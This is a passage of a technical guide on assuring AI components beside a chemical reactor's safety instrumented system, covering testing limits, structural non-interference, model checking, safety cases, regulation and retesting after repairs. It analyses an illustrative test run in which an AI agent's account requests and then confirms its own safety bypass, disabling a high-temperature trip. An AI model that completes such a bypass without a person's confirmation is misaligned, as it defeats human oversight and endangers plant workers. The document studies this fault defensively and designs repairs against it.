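| SIL 2 | 0.000001 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0000001 | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00000001 | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 |

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) gives 3 million hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The SIL 4 figure agrees with the limits in the standard, but the SIL 1 figure is ten times too high and would be enough for SIL 2.

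The trip in the example acts on rare demands, so it needs evidence from 300 demands rather than from a number of hours. At one demand every ten years, collecting that evidence would take 3,000 years.

Annex D of Part 7 of the standard gives "initial guidelines" for this method. Ladkin and Littlewood find the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. They report that many developers would like to "put in the numbers" and get a SIL. In their example, a client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3, which requires 30 million. The claim fails despite the sufficient hours because everything the system receives between start-up and shutdown counts as one input, and the same sequence will almost certainly never occur again.

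IEC (2026) lists a revised Annex D, with new explanations and examples, among the changes in the next edition of Part 7. The new wording may make the conditions clearer, but it can't reduce the number of hours required, because that number follows from the arithmetic.

Another approach for AI inside a safety function, which Braband and Schäbe propose, is to treat the model's errors as random failures and give them part of the function's failure budget. If the hot-spot detector received a tenth of the SIL 2 limit of 0.01, its developers would have to show a miss rate below 0.001, which takes 3,000 independent overheating events. Because failure-free experience is so hard to collect, they conclude that the developer must disclose the model and an assessor must analyse it. Their worked example sorts objects by a single measured number, and nobody can yet analyse a large neural network that way.

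### Resting the claim on structure

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) compare two arguments that a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb. One is that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material. The other is that the core does contain enough, but the calculated probability of a meltdown arranging it in a way that would explode is very low. They consider the first argument much stronger because it doesn't depend on a probability.

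Non-interference allows the same kind of argument, in two forms. Either no route exists from the AI output to the safety function, as with a one-way link, or a route exists but the logic prevents it from blocking a trip, as with an AI input that can only add votes. Neither form depends on how often the AI component is wrong, so the claim still holds if the model or supplier changes or the component is attacked. A structural argument also avoids having to show that every possible change in the AI's behaviour is safe, a requirement that leads Adelard to consider continuously learning systems infeasible to assure in most cases.

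Tests then check that the built system matches the design. A single accepted write disproves the claim that the gateway blocks writes to the trip limit. Repeating a refused write at the same address, even a thousand times, adds almost no evidence beyond the first refusal, so the tester should vary the address, account and plant state instead.

Such tests are necessary because designers can be wrong about how their own systems are structured. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The software had no use for location data, and the developer had tried to avoid any such dependence. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. A tester should likewise cut off the AI component, overload it and let it misbehave, even where the drawings show no connection between it and the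 safety instrumented system.

Structure doesn't replace the PFD calculation, which still has to cover sticking valves and failed thermocouples, so the safety case needs both.

### What model checking adds

In model checking, engineers describe a system as a set of states and the steps between them, and a program searches every state the system can reach. If a forbidden state is reachable, the program prints the steps that lead to it.

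A small model of the example's bypass exchange needs to include only the position of the enable switch, any pending request, the sender of each message and whether the bypass is active. The engineer uses a model checker to find out whether a bypass can ever be active without a person's confirmation. The checker finds the sequence from run 19, in which the switch is on and the agent requests a bypass and then confirms its own request. It would have found this sequence in seconds, before anyone had built a cabinet.

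The AI component is easy to include because it can be treated as an input that takes any value at any moment, so nobody has to model how it works. Checking the neural network itself would be much harder. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), formal methods can certify only restricted kinds of robustness and don't scale to large, deep networks, so learned components have to be verified by testing instead.

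In *Safe Failure Fraction Verification and Optimization in Industrial Drive Systems*, Hasrat, Kang and Graulund (2025) applied model checking to a real motor drive from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. Its SIL 3 function, Safe Torque Off, removes power from the motor through two independent channels. They modelled each block with clocks so that the checker could also handle delays, and ran 12 queries on the model.

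Seven queries described behaviour the drive should have, and the checker confirmed them all. For example, the motor stops when both power stages are inactive, and it is off within a set time window after the diagnostics detect a fault. The other five described dangerous states, such as a motor that still runs after a request to remove its power. The checker reported these as "invalid", which is the desired answer because it means the model can't reach those states.

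The results apply to a model that differs from the real drive. Danfoss does not disclose how it implements part of the function, so the model represents that part with a single general block. The model also assumes a 50% chance of a new fault at each diagnostic check, which runs once a minute. Any real drive would soon fail at that rate. This fault rate doesn't weaken the 12 results, because they come from a search that covers every state regardless of how likely it is. It does weaken the second half of the work, in which a learning program raises the share of safe or detected failures to the 90% target. The model lets the program influence whether the diagnostics detect a fault, which isn't possible in a real circuit.

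A check of the example's safety logic would leave out anything that the model leaves out:

- **Permissions.** An engineer who believes that only operators can confirm a bypass will build a model in which only operators can, and the check will pass.
- **Hardware.** The model's valve closes in 12 s because somebody typed 12.
- **Translation.** The program in the controller may differ from the model, through a mistake or a later edit.
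- **The limits themselves.** The checker can't know whether harm really starts at 235 °C.

Large programs have too many states to search, so engineers simplify the model and must justify each simplification in the safety case. IEC (2026) says the next edition of IEC 61508-3 clarifies the requirements on formal methods throughout the software lifecycle and refers to a separate 2024 specification on these methods.

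Model checking is probably most useful here for choosing tests. Each trace that reaches a forbidden state becomes a bench test, and each assumption in the model becomes a site check. In the example, one assumption would be that the agent's account cannot send confirmations, which takes a minute to test.

### The example's safety case

A safety case sets out a top claim, breaks it into sub-claims and supports each with evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, now advocate a stricter form called Assurance 2.0, in which the sub-claims together must entail the claim above them. Anyone can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of the case. The people writing the case must either refute the doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk, and they keep the doubt and their answer on file.

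The following case is for the illustrative reactor as it stood after the first sheet of 72 runs, before any repair. Its top claim is:

**While the assumptions hold, no output of the optimiser or the agent can, without an action by a person, stop either safety function from closing the feed valve within 25 s of a demand.**

The assumptions are:

1. Harm becomes unavoidable at 235 °C and not before.
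2. The optimiser and the agent are the only AI components, and they have only the accounts on file.
3. The engineering station has no AI software and no remote access.
4. Technicians test the sensors and the valve every year.
5. Nobody has taken over an account that belongs to a person. A separate security assessment covers this.

Each route from the earlier trace has its own sub-claim.

| Route | Sub-claim | Structural reason | Check on the built system | Status |
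|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip limit | No AI account can change it | The gateway passes no write to it | Attempted writes; runs 21, 45 and 69 | Supported |
| Sensor range | No AI account can rescale a thermocouple signal | A switch inside each transmitter blocks changes | Attempted changes; heated block | Supported |
| Bypass | No AI account can complete a bypass | A person must confirm it | Run 19 | **Refuted** |
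| Reset | No reset reopens the valve above 210 °C | The logic ignores resets while the temperature is high | Resets every second for 10 minutes; restart with the reset bit stuck at 1 | Supported |
| Plant mode | No batch step suspends a trip | The trip logic doesn't read the batch step | Wrong, frozen and missing steps | Supported |
| Feed valve | The control system can't hold it open | The SIS vents the valve's air directly | Valve commanded open during a trip | Supported |
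| Network | Traffic can't delay a trip by more than 1 s | Sensors and valve have their own cables | Flood runs, with the real models at full load | Supported |
| Process speed | Heating never exceeds 0.7 °C per second | The control system limits feed times concentration | Simulated cooling failures | Supported if the simulation is accurate |

One refuted sub-claim defeats the top claim, so the reactor should not start up with the agent's account in its present form. The seven supported rows don't compensate for run 19, and nobody should average the results.

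The top claim does not cover the AI's advice to operators, because that advice acts through a person and nothing in the design prevents a supervisor from believing it. The owner has run 29 simulator exercises in which nobody accepted a wrong bypass recommendation, which gives an upper limit of about 10% on the probability of acceptance. The safety case records acceptance of wrong advice as a remaining risk and passes the figure to the risk analysis.

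The more sub-claims there are, the more confident the owner must be in each. If the owner were 95% confident in each of eight, and errors in them were independent, confidence that all eight hold would be 0.95⁸, or 66%. In the worst case, the doubts add up to 40%. Keeping the total doubt below 5% would require less than about 0.6% doubt about each sub-claim. Few engineers can judge their own confidence that finely, so it is usually better to remove a route than to argue that it is safe.

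### One sub-claim in full

The first sub-claim in the table is that no AI account can change the high-temperature trip limit from 210 °C. The limit can change only through a write across the gateway or a program change from the engineering station. The gateway's list does not include the limit's address. No AI account exists on the engineering station, and the controller's key switch blocks program changes when it is in the "run" position.

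The evidence is as follows:

- The controller's manual and the program listing show the two ways of changing the limit.
- The gateway's list, exported on the bench and again on site, is identical in both places.
- On the bench, the stand-in used each AI account in turn to write a changed value to all 65,536 registers. The limit was still 210 °C afterwards.
- On site, the controller never received an attempted write of the existing value, 210 °C, because the gateway refused it.
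- A harmless program change failed with the key in "run".
- In runs 21, 45 and 69, the stand-in wrote to addresses that the AI doesn't own, and the valve shut after 17.5, 17.6 and 17.5 s.

The three timings are good evidence because raising the limit by even 1 °C would have added 2 s. A year without a reported change to the limit would be much weaker evidence, since there would probably have been no change to report even if the route had been open but unused. Assurance 2.0 assesses all evidence in this way, by how much it adds to prior belief and whether it would also support the opposite claim.

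The safety case also separates measurements from the conclusions the owner wants to draw. In the bench test, 65,536 writes left the limit unchanged. This shows that no AI account can change the limit only if every write has to go through one of the registers tested. One of the doubts on file is whether that condition holds.

| Doubt | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway may load a default list after a power cut | Testers cut its power and repeated the writes, which the gateway refused | Refuted |
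| The gateway may accept messages in another protocol | A scan found a second protocol in use for maintenance. Engineers disabled it and repeated the scan and the writes | Refuted |
| Somebody may leave the key in "program" | An alarm sounds, but the route through the engineering station has one barrier fewer until someone responds | Accepted as a remaining risk |
| A changed sensor range would have the same effect as a changed limit | The sub-claim on sensor ranges covers it | Moved |

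The second doubt concerned a real fault. If the doubt had been deleted after the fix, a future engineer might enable the maintenance protocol again without knowing why it was off.

### The records behind the case

An assessor who wasn't present for the tests has to be able to check each result. The CASS Scheme Association's *CASS-508-SW* (2023), a template for assessing software under IEC 61508-3, shows one way to make this possible. Each topic has a row listing the relevant clauses, with spaces for supporting documents and the assessor's comments, so a claim with no documents listed is easy to spot.

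| Record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Versions | Safety controller program and firmware, control system configuration, gateway software, AI model, its instructions, stand-in |
| Wiring and permitted writes | Current drawings, the gateway's list, the rights of every AI account |
| Raw timings | Clock times for the sensor, the controller's output and the valve, for every run |
| Failures | The messages sent, the state of the plant, and what people decided afterwards |
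| Deviations | Each departure from the written procedure, the reason and the person who approved it |
| Independence | Who employs and pays the tester and the assessor, and what part they had in the design |

Unlike pass/fail marks, raw timings let engineers correct a result if an instrument turns out to be wrong. For example, if the reference thermometer read 1 °C too low, the 17.9 s recorded for run 41 was really 19.9 s, which is still within the limit.

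The record of run 19 should include the position of the enable switch. Without it, a reader would see that three runs had the same failure and the same demand but only two passed, and might attribute the difference to chance.

If the supplier of a remotely hosted model doesn't disclose its version, the owner may be unable to record it, but can still record the date, product name, settings and instructions. The missing version doesn't affect the structural sub-claims, because they hold for any output. It matters a great deal for the exercises on operator advice, since a more persuasive model could suddenly make the 10% figure out of date.

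Independence needs a written record because it is hard to reconstruct afterwards. The changes in the next edition of IEC 61508-1 include requirements on levels of independence for assurance activities and more detailed requirements on people's competence (IEC, 2026). The next edition of Part 3 also gathers its requirements on traceability, the links from each requirement to its design and tests, into one table for the whole life of the software.

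### Criticism of safety cases

The usual objection to safety cases is that their writers want them to succeed. The owner has already bought the optimiser and the project is late, so the writers look for evidence that supports the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby have long supported safety cases, but they share this concern. They name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards, and find that the cases they see in AI are often not sceptical enough.

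To reduce bias, Bloomfield and Rushby propose recording doubts and writing a counter-case, in which someone argues for the opposite conclusion. In the example, a colleague could have been asked to show that the agent *can* disable the high-temperature function during start-up. The colleague would have read the start-up procedure, noticed that it turns the enable switch on, and tried a bypass. An author who sets out to show that bypasses are safe is more likely to stop at the words "a person must confirm". Bloomfield and Rushby base their proposal on experience rather than a controlled comparison, so how much bias these methods remove is uncertain. A counter-case also does little good if its author reports to the project manager.

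False assurance is a harder problem, because a case can be logically sound and still rest on a wrong assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures behind accidents of modern aircraft to the requirements, and point out that none of these accidents came from a failure to verify that the system met its specification. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the airflow.

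The example reactor could fail in the same way. At the permitted 0.7 °C per second, a 17.5 s trip lets the temperature reach 222.25 °C. If harm begins at 220 °C instead of 235 °C, every sub-claim about the AI could be true and the reactor would still be damaged. No interlock test can reveal this. The first assumption in the case therefore needs its own evidence from chemists, and deserves more attention than further repeats of the refused-write test.

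Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt the evidence that AI developers usually provide. They say random testing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and robustness checks give very low confidence when nobody understands how the model works. They propose a strongly assured guard outside the model, which in a process plant is the SIS. They compare correcting a model by adjusting it further to a fox guarding the henhouse. A supplier's test results for the agent therefore belong in the file as background, and the top claim shouldn't depend on them.

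Length makes these problems worse, because few people read a case of several hundred pages closely, and they can't question the parts they haven't read. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the evaluators write a short statement explaining why the system is safe and under what conditions. They also want more automation, so that a case can keep up with frequent changes.

Automating the writing of safety cases may introduce new bias. Adelard mentions safety cases among the documents that generative AI might write in the nuclear industry. A language model can produce a fluent argument for almost any claim, including a false one, and fluent text makes gaps harder to notice. Asking the model for doubts is safer, because a bad doubt wastes ten minutes of an engineer's time, while a bad argument may lead to the loss of a reactor. The agent that the safety case is about should neither write the argument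 nor raise the doubts.

### Who may ask for the file

The first reader of the safety case is usually a functional safety assessor. IEC 61511 requires an assessment before the plant takes in hazardous material, and the assessor may ask for any of the records above. The National Academies include documentation of all changes, including maintenance, in their outline of the process, so the safety case has to be kept up to date after start-up.

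In the United States, the workplace safety agency OSHA requires plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals to document every inspection and test of their interlocks and shutdown systems, with the date, the tester's name, the equipment and the result. The EU's Seveso III Directive requires the larger sites of this kind to give the authorities a safety report. Neither rule was written with AI in mind, but OSHA's requirement still covers an interlock test run with a stand-in for an AI component.

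Nuclear regulators have studied the subject in more depth. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned the Adelard report and had earlier co-funded research in which Adelard wrote example safety, security and environment cases for AI systems. In September 2024, ONR and its Canadian and American counterparts published joint considerations for AI in nuclear applications. Adelard still describes regulation in this area as emerging, so an operator should expect questions that aren't yet on any checklist.

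The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation in the summer of 2026. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that AI with a safety function in a machine now comes mainly under the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers should not need two separate conformity assessments.

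| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus is in force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's duties for AI safety components in other regulated products; deadline for adding high-risk AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation |

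The dates for the AI Act's high-risk duties come from a European Parliament summary. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms that the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

From January 2027, a manufacturer of a robot with an AI person detector must meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements, but the regulation's specific requirements for high-risk AI may not arrive for another 18 months. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to taking machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope, because workers can die if such a component fails. EUROGIP argues that lawmakers have moved the obligations, not abolished them, though it concedes that much depends on the content of the later act. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show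 that they comply.

Two requirements in the Machinery Regulation resemble what these tests cover. The regulation forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules, including those made during a learning phase, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. It also requires a log of safety software versions that covers five years after each upload. A manufacturer with complete version records and attempted-write tests has much of the evidence it needs for both.

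For process plants, the answer depends on what the plant supplies. The AI Act lists safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as stand-alone high-risk systems, so a gas network operator should prepare for December 2027. An optimiser on a chemical reactor may fall outside both laws, in which case its owner would answer mainly to the functional safety assessor and the process safety regulator, who can already ask for the same file.

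## Repairing a failed interlock test and retesting

The example reactor can't start up until engineers have resolved the failure in run 19, in which the agent's account requested a bypass, confirmed its own request and so disabled the high-temperature function. The repair has to prevent this without creating another way to disable the function. It will also change the system that the other 71 runs tested, so the engineers have to decide which of those results they can still use.

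### Making the plant safe

A fault found during validation can't hurt anyone yet, because the reactor contains only water. On a plant in production, the owner should remove the AI's write access and return to conventional control before anyone looks for the cause.

An administrator disables the agent's account and ends any open session, because telling the agent to stop isn't enough. A technician removes the bypass. The tester then tries to write an existing value from the account to confirm that it no longer has access. Disconnecting the optimiser is also sensible until engineers know the cause, even though it has its own account. The control system returns the setpoint to 180 °C, operators follow the written start-up procedure without the agent, and the bypass enable switch stays off.

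If the agent has already worked on a live plant, engineers should compare the safety controller's bypass log with the agent's messages, because each match marks a period without protection.

A repair sometimes takes a safety function out of service while the plant is running. In that case, the second edition of IEC 61511 requires a maximum time in bypass and compensating measures that keep the process safe (Derbyshire, 2016, *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means*).

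### Finding the cause

The log of run 19 leaves three possible causes of the failure: the enable switch, the agent's permissions and the way the safety controller checks a confirmation. Engineers connect an enable switch to the bench, which lacked one, and change one condition at a time.

| Enable switch | Who requests | Who confirms | Bypass set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Agent | Agent | Yes |
| Off | Agent | Agent | No |
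| On | Agent | Nobody | No |
| On | Agent | Operator | Yes |
| On | Operator | Agent | Yes |

The safety controller receives all these messages from the control system and can't identify which account sent them. The test therefore failed because a confirmation can come from the same side as the request. In the other modes, the enable switch hides this fault but doesn't correct it.

The last row shows that if an operator requests a bypass and then reconsiders, the agent can still complete it. Run 19 did not reveal this.

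### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Repeat of run 19 | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct or retrain the agent | Fails again | The route is still open |
| Keep the enable switch off during start-up | Passes | Somebody leaves it on |
| Remove the agent's right to send bypass messages | Passes | Somebody widens its permissions later |
| Gateway rule against bypass messages from AI accounts | Passes | The control system labels a message with the wrong account |
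| Hardwired key for each confirmation | Passes | A person confirms the wrong request |

Changing the agent can't make run 19 pass, because the stand-in replaces the agent in that run. It can only make dangerous requests rarer. If retraining reduced them from one start-up in 50 to one in 5,000, the fault would disable the function in 0.004% of demands instead of 0.4%, given that one demand in five occurs during start-up. But showing the lower rate with 95% confidence would take 15,000 start-ups without a bypass, and the count would restart with the next model version. The training also wouldn't restrain an attacker who took over the account.

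*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) notes another drawback of retraining. Engineers can't analyse its effects in fine detail, so they have to revalidate the whole learned system each time. If an independent safety mechanism contains the model's errors, however, they can treat the model as not safety-related. An owner who relies on retraining as the repair must therefore revalidate the system after every later update. Better instructions still help by reducing needless requests, but they don't remove the path through which an AI output can suppress the safety system.

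The gateway can't enforce the rule on its own, because it can't identify which account sent a bypass message either. Engineers would have to make the control system attach the original account's name to the message, and the rule would then depend on equipment not built to SIL 2.

The hardwired key avoids this dependence. It replaces the third message of the bypass exchange and connects directly to an input of the safety controller. The controller sets a bypass only if the key turns from "off" to "on" within 30 s of the controller returning the request. A key jammed in the "on" position cannot confirm a request, because the controller detects no change. The safety controller itself drives a small display that shows the sensor's name, so that the supervisor doesn't confirm the agent's request by mistake.

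The key is the best choice here because no software can supply the confirmation, although it costs more than the other repairs and a supervisor acting on bad advice can still turn it. The engineers also remove the bypass commands from the agent's account, which takes a few minutes and adds a second barrier.

### What clause 17 requires before the work starts

The key requires a change to the safety controller's program, so it counts as a modification of the SIS. Clause 17 of IEC 61511 covers modifications. In the 2003 wording, which the Bureau of Indian Standards text reproduces, it sets these conditions:

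- The owner has a procedure for authorising and controlling changes.
- The request identifies the work and the hazards it may affect.
- An analysis determines the effect on functional safety.
- If the change affects safety, the project returns to the first phase of the safety life cycle that it affects.
- Nobody starts the work without proper authorisation.

In run 19 the program did what its specification required, but the specification did not define who may confirm a bypass. The team therefore has to go back to the safety requirements specification, add that only the key can confirm one, and then work forward through design, programming, bench tests and validation. If a programmer had mistyped a condition, the team could go back only as far as programming. But if the team corrected only the program here, another programmer might follow the old specification years later and restore the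 fault.

Some changes go back further. An optimiser that makes the reactor heat faster affects the hazard analysis, because it reduces the time available.

Engineers should do the impact analysis before deciding that a change is harmless. In *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?*, the equipment maker ABB criticises engineers who assess only the changes they already believe affect the SIS. For example, new colours on an operator's screen may look unrelated to safety but slow the response to an important alarm. ABB also wants repairs after a failed proof test to go through impact analysis, and repairs after a failed interlock test should too.

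For the hardwired key, the analysis would find that the new code runs in the same processor as both trips and might slow them.

Clause 17 also requires records of tests showing that the change works and tests showing that it hasn't harmed the unmodified parts. This is why engineers repeat runs that have already passed.

### Choosing the retests

The runs most likely to fail should come first, so that a poor repair costs half an hour instead of a week.

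1. **Repeat run 19** with the same messages and the enable switch on. The bypass must stay off and the valve must shut in about 17.5 s.
2. **Set a legitimate bypass** with the key, then remove it. A repair that blocked every bypass would pass run 19, but it would soon tempt technicians to wire around it.
3. **Repeat the other 11 runs** with bypass requests, reset requests or writes to addresses the AI doesn't own. Together with run 19 these are runs 19 to 22, 43 to 46 and 67 to 70, and they take six hours.
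4. **Repeat the remaining 60 runs** if the gateway or the safety program has changed. They take another 30 hours.

Runs 43 and 67 originally passed only because the enable switch was off. The tester now leaves the switch on for all 12 runs so that this weak protection doesn't hide the same fault again.

If engineers had only removed a permission from the agent's account, the 12 runs would be enough. The gateway and the safety program would be identical to the versions already tested, and the change could affect only what that account sends.

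The hardwired key changes the safety program, so all 72 runs should be repeated, although there is a reasonable case for repeating fewer. The first edition of IEC 61511 required a full proof test after a change to the logic, but allowed partial testing with appropriate review. Its guidance, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, recommends a cause-and-effect test of the modified parts before they go online. A full repeat also loses a week of production and wears the valve, and each run is another chance to leave a forced value behind.

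The reason for repeating the full test is that a program change can affect distant parts of the program. For example, the new code might reuse a memory location that the low-flow trip needs, and none of the bypass runs with a high-temperature demand would reveal it. The current edition also allows less choice, since according to Derbyshire any change to the application program should be followed by a full validation as well as a proof test. Because validation has to show that connected systems don't interfere with the SIS, leaving out the AI runs would be hard to justify.

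A shorter retest is easier to defend if only the gateway has changed and the old and new lists differ by only one line. The tester could then do all 72 runs on the bench. On site, the 12 runs plus one for each of the other ten AI failures would take 11 hours.

### Adding a test for the fault

The bench work showed that the agent could confirm an operator's request, which the original test sheet did not cover. Testing this thirteenth AI failure in three modes against two demands adds six runs, for a total of 78 runs and 39 hours. The low-flow trip has no bypass command, but its runs will catch the problem if somebody adds one later.

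The tester should first run the new test on the unrepaired version, on the bench. If the test passes there, it can't detect the fault and needs correcting.

The retest record has to identify the equipment as well as the software. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) warns that many experienced commissioning engineers don't realise they must record serial numbers. Without them, nobody can later tell which items the team tested.

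If all 78 runs pass, the owner marks the bypass sub-claim in the safety case as supported, and an administrator compares the agent's permissions with those on file. The agent gets its account back only after both steps.

### Accidents after a repair or modification

In each of the following accidents, work on a protective system left it unable to function, and people kept relying on it. None of these accidents involved AI.

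On 15 August 2017, a passenger train leaving London Waterloo hit a stationary engineering train at 13 mph. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch describes the cause in *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018). A set of points, the movable rails that direct a train from one track to another, was in the wrong position. Signalling equipment should have detected this, but extra wiring prevented it from doing so. Both the driver and the signaller saw indications that the route was safe.

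Someone had added the wiring to get round a problem with the test equipment, whose designers had not allowed for later changes to the signalling. RAIB found that several of the people in charge knew the equipment might stop matching the signalling but did nothing to control the risk. Modern Railways' *A temporary wire left in place was the cause* reports that no signalling designer reviewed the wire and that investigators found no test log for it. The example's bench also did not match the plant, because it was missing the enable switch. Engineers should therefore update the test rig whenever they change the system, and remove every temporary connection before the plant restarts.

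Two trains had crossed the same points safely earlier that morning, but they came from the other direction, so their wheels pushed the points towards the correct position. Normal operation after a modification can be just as misleading on a reactor, where the first real demand on the interlock may not come for years.

RAIB saw similarities with the 1988 collision at Clapham Junction, which killed 35 people. The inquiry into that accident had also found serious deficiencies in how the railway modified and tested its signalling.

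In June 2009, two Washington Metro trains collided near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, according to Washington Examiner's *NTSB on Metro crash* (2009). Five days earlier, a crew had replaced part of a track circuit, which detects whether a train is on a section of track. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the circuit then began to behave erratically, but the crew left without resolving the problem. The next day, technicians tested the circuit by placing a single shunt, which imitates a train, across the rails. The circuit passed the test, and although the technicians also noticed the erratic behaviour, they assumed that the first crew would return.

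The prescribed test required particular shunt positions. A copy of the investigators' conclusions in *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten* states that the correct positions would have revealed the failure on either day. A better test had existed since a near collision in 2005. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Communicator* (2011) explains that this test would have found the faulty circuit, but the Metro never adopted it across the system. Likewise, the example's six new runs will be useless if they are recorded only in the report on run 19 and never added to the standard test sheet.

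At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, testing a high-level switch could disable it. The switch, installed on Tank 912 in July 2004, was meant to stop the flow of fuel if the tank became too full. The official report *Buncefield* explains that the switch had a test lever, which a padlock had to hold in the working position. The installers thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering and left it off. After periodic tests, the lever stayed in the inoperable position or could fall into it. In December 2005 the tank overflowed, and the explosion injured more than 40 people. The last check after a test should therefore confirm that the function can still act, even if it acted during the test.

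### Later changes to the AI and the plant

The owner needs rules for what to retest after later changes, or people will argue about it at every update. The most useful distinction is between changes that affect the boundary between the AI and the safety function and changes that affect only the AI's behaviour behind it.

| Change | Boundary affected? | Interlock retest in the example |
|---|---|---|
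| New model version or retraining | Usually not | None, if the conditions below hold |
| New tool or permission for the agent | Yes | Attempted writes with the new access, then the 18 runs on requests, confirmations and writes |
| Supplier's silent update | Unknown | None if checks find the boundary unchanged |
| Changed trip limit | Yes | All 78 runs if it requires a new safety program |
| Replaced safety valve | Yes | Proof test, leak test, and a trip while the control system commands the feed open |

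A new model version needs no interlock retest if all these conditions hold:

- The earlier tests covered whatever the account can send, not just what the old model usually sent.
- The account, permissions, tools, connections and message formats are the same.
- The new version puts no more load on shared computers and networks than the tests did.
- The model has no part in the trip decision, or can only add trips.

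The stand-in makes this possible because its results do not depend on the model. The new version of the model may still give more persuasive wrong advice or drive the reactor closer to its limits, so the owner has to repeat the operator exercises and review the expected demand rate.

A new permission can change what the agent is able to do even if the model is unchanged. For example, a maintenance planner might ask for the agent to be able to edit transmitter settings, which takes a minute to grant and may let the agent rescale a thermocouple. Someone other than the agent's users should approve such requests, and an agent should never be able to extend its own access.

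A plant owner can't react to a supplier's update without knowing about it. To detect unannounced updates, the plant can compare the permissions and the gateway's list with the filed copies every day, and raise an alarm if message formats, response times or request rates change. If the supplier can also add tools remotely, it can change the boundary without notice, so the plant needs to block new tools until it has tested them.

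Changing a trip limit can undermine a sub-claim about the AI even if the AI stays the same. If engineers raise the limit from 210 °C to 215 °C to avoid needless trips, only 20 °C remains before harm becomes unavoidable. At the permitted heating rate of 0.7 °C per second, the time available falls from about 36 s to 29 s. The trip takes 17.5 s, which is more than half of that time. To meet the half rule, the optimiser's limits would have to cap the heating rate at about 0.57 °C per second.

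A replacement valve needs to be timed. If it takes 20 s to close instead of 12 s, the whole trip takes 25.5 s and fails the 25 s limit. Derbyshire notes that the second edition requires a proof test after any repair. Modern Railways' *Clapham seems to have faded from the corporate memory* explains that on British railways, engineers must test that the interlocking still works as intended after a like-for-like replacement. After a design change, they must also check it against the underlying safety principles.

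Changes outside the SIS can also alter how much risk reduction a plant needs. The 61508 Association lists adjusted setpoints and different internal parts in a control valve among the seemingly simple changes that can do this. The optimiser adjusts a setpoint every minute, so nobody can analyse each adjustment. The owner has to analyse the whole permitted range once, and again if anyone widens it.

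### Periodic tests and monitoring

The mechanism that refuses writes doesn't wear out like a valve, but changes to permissions and procedures can stop it from working. The yearly proof test is a convenient time to repeat some of the AI runs. In the example, the 13 high-temperature runs in start-up mode would take six and a half hours and cover the period when the enable switch is most likely to be on. These runs can't replace the proof test, which has to find hidden failures in each sensor, the safety controller and the valve.

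According to IEC's 2020 explanation of the second edition, existing systems tend to change piece by piece. Five partial retests may each be reasonable and still leave the five changes untested together. The owner could schedule the full sheet after a set number of partial retests, or at the next long shutdown. The second edition also requires periodic functional safety assessments during operation, which are a good time to review all the AI changes since the last assessment.

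The 2003 text also requires that, between tests, owners monitor equipment failures and the causes of demands and false trips. For the example reactor, the following signs, with illustrative figures, would also deserve attention.

| What to monitor | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass requests from the agent | 40 in a day instead of 2 a week | Silent update, loop or attack |
| Refused writes | An address not seen before | New tool or outdated address list |
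| Permissions and gateway list | Any difference from the filed copy | Unrecorded change |
| Feed times concentration | Long periods at the limit | Optimiser pushing for output |
| Trip time, in tests and real trips | More than 1 s slower than the baseline | Sticking valve or slower safety controller |
| Demands | Two in one year | More aggressive setpoints or failing equipment |

If the true demand rate is one every ten years and demands are independent, the chance of two or more in a given year is only about 0.5%. After two demands in a year, the owner should therefore look for a cause immediately instead of waiting for a third.

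In its Fort Totten report, NTSB recommends looking for leading indicators in operating data, inspections, audits and staff reports. A clear indicator at Buncefield was the level gauge on Tank 912, which stuck 14 times in the three and a half months after the tank returned from maintenance. Supervisors sometimes logged the fault and sometimes just freed the gauge, and nobody established why it kept sticking. It stuck again on the night of the explosion, so none of its alarms sounded.

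A refused bypass request is easy to ignore because the barrier worked and production continued. One named person should review the refusals every week and find out why the agent made each request.
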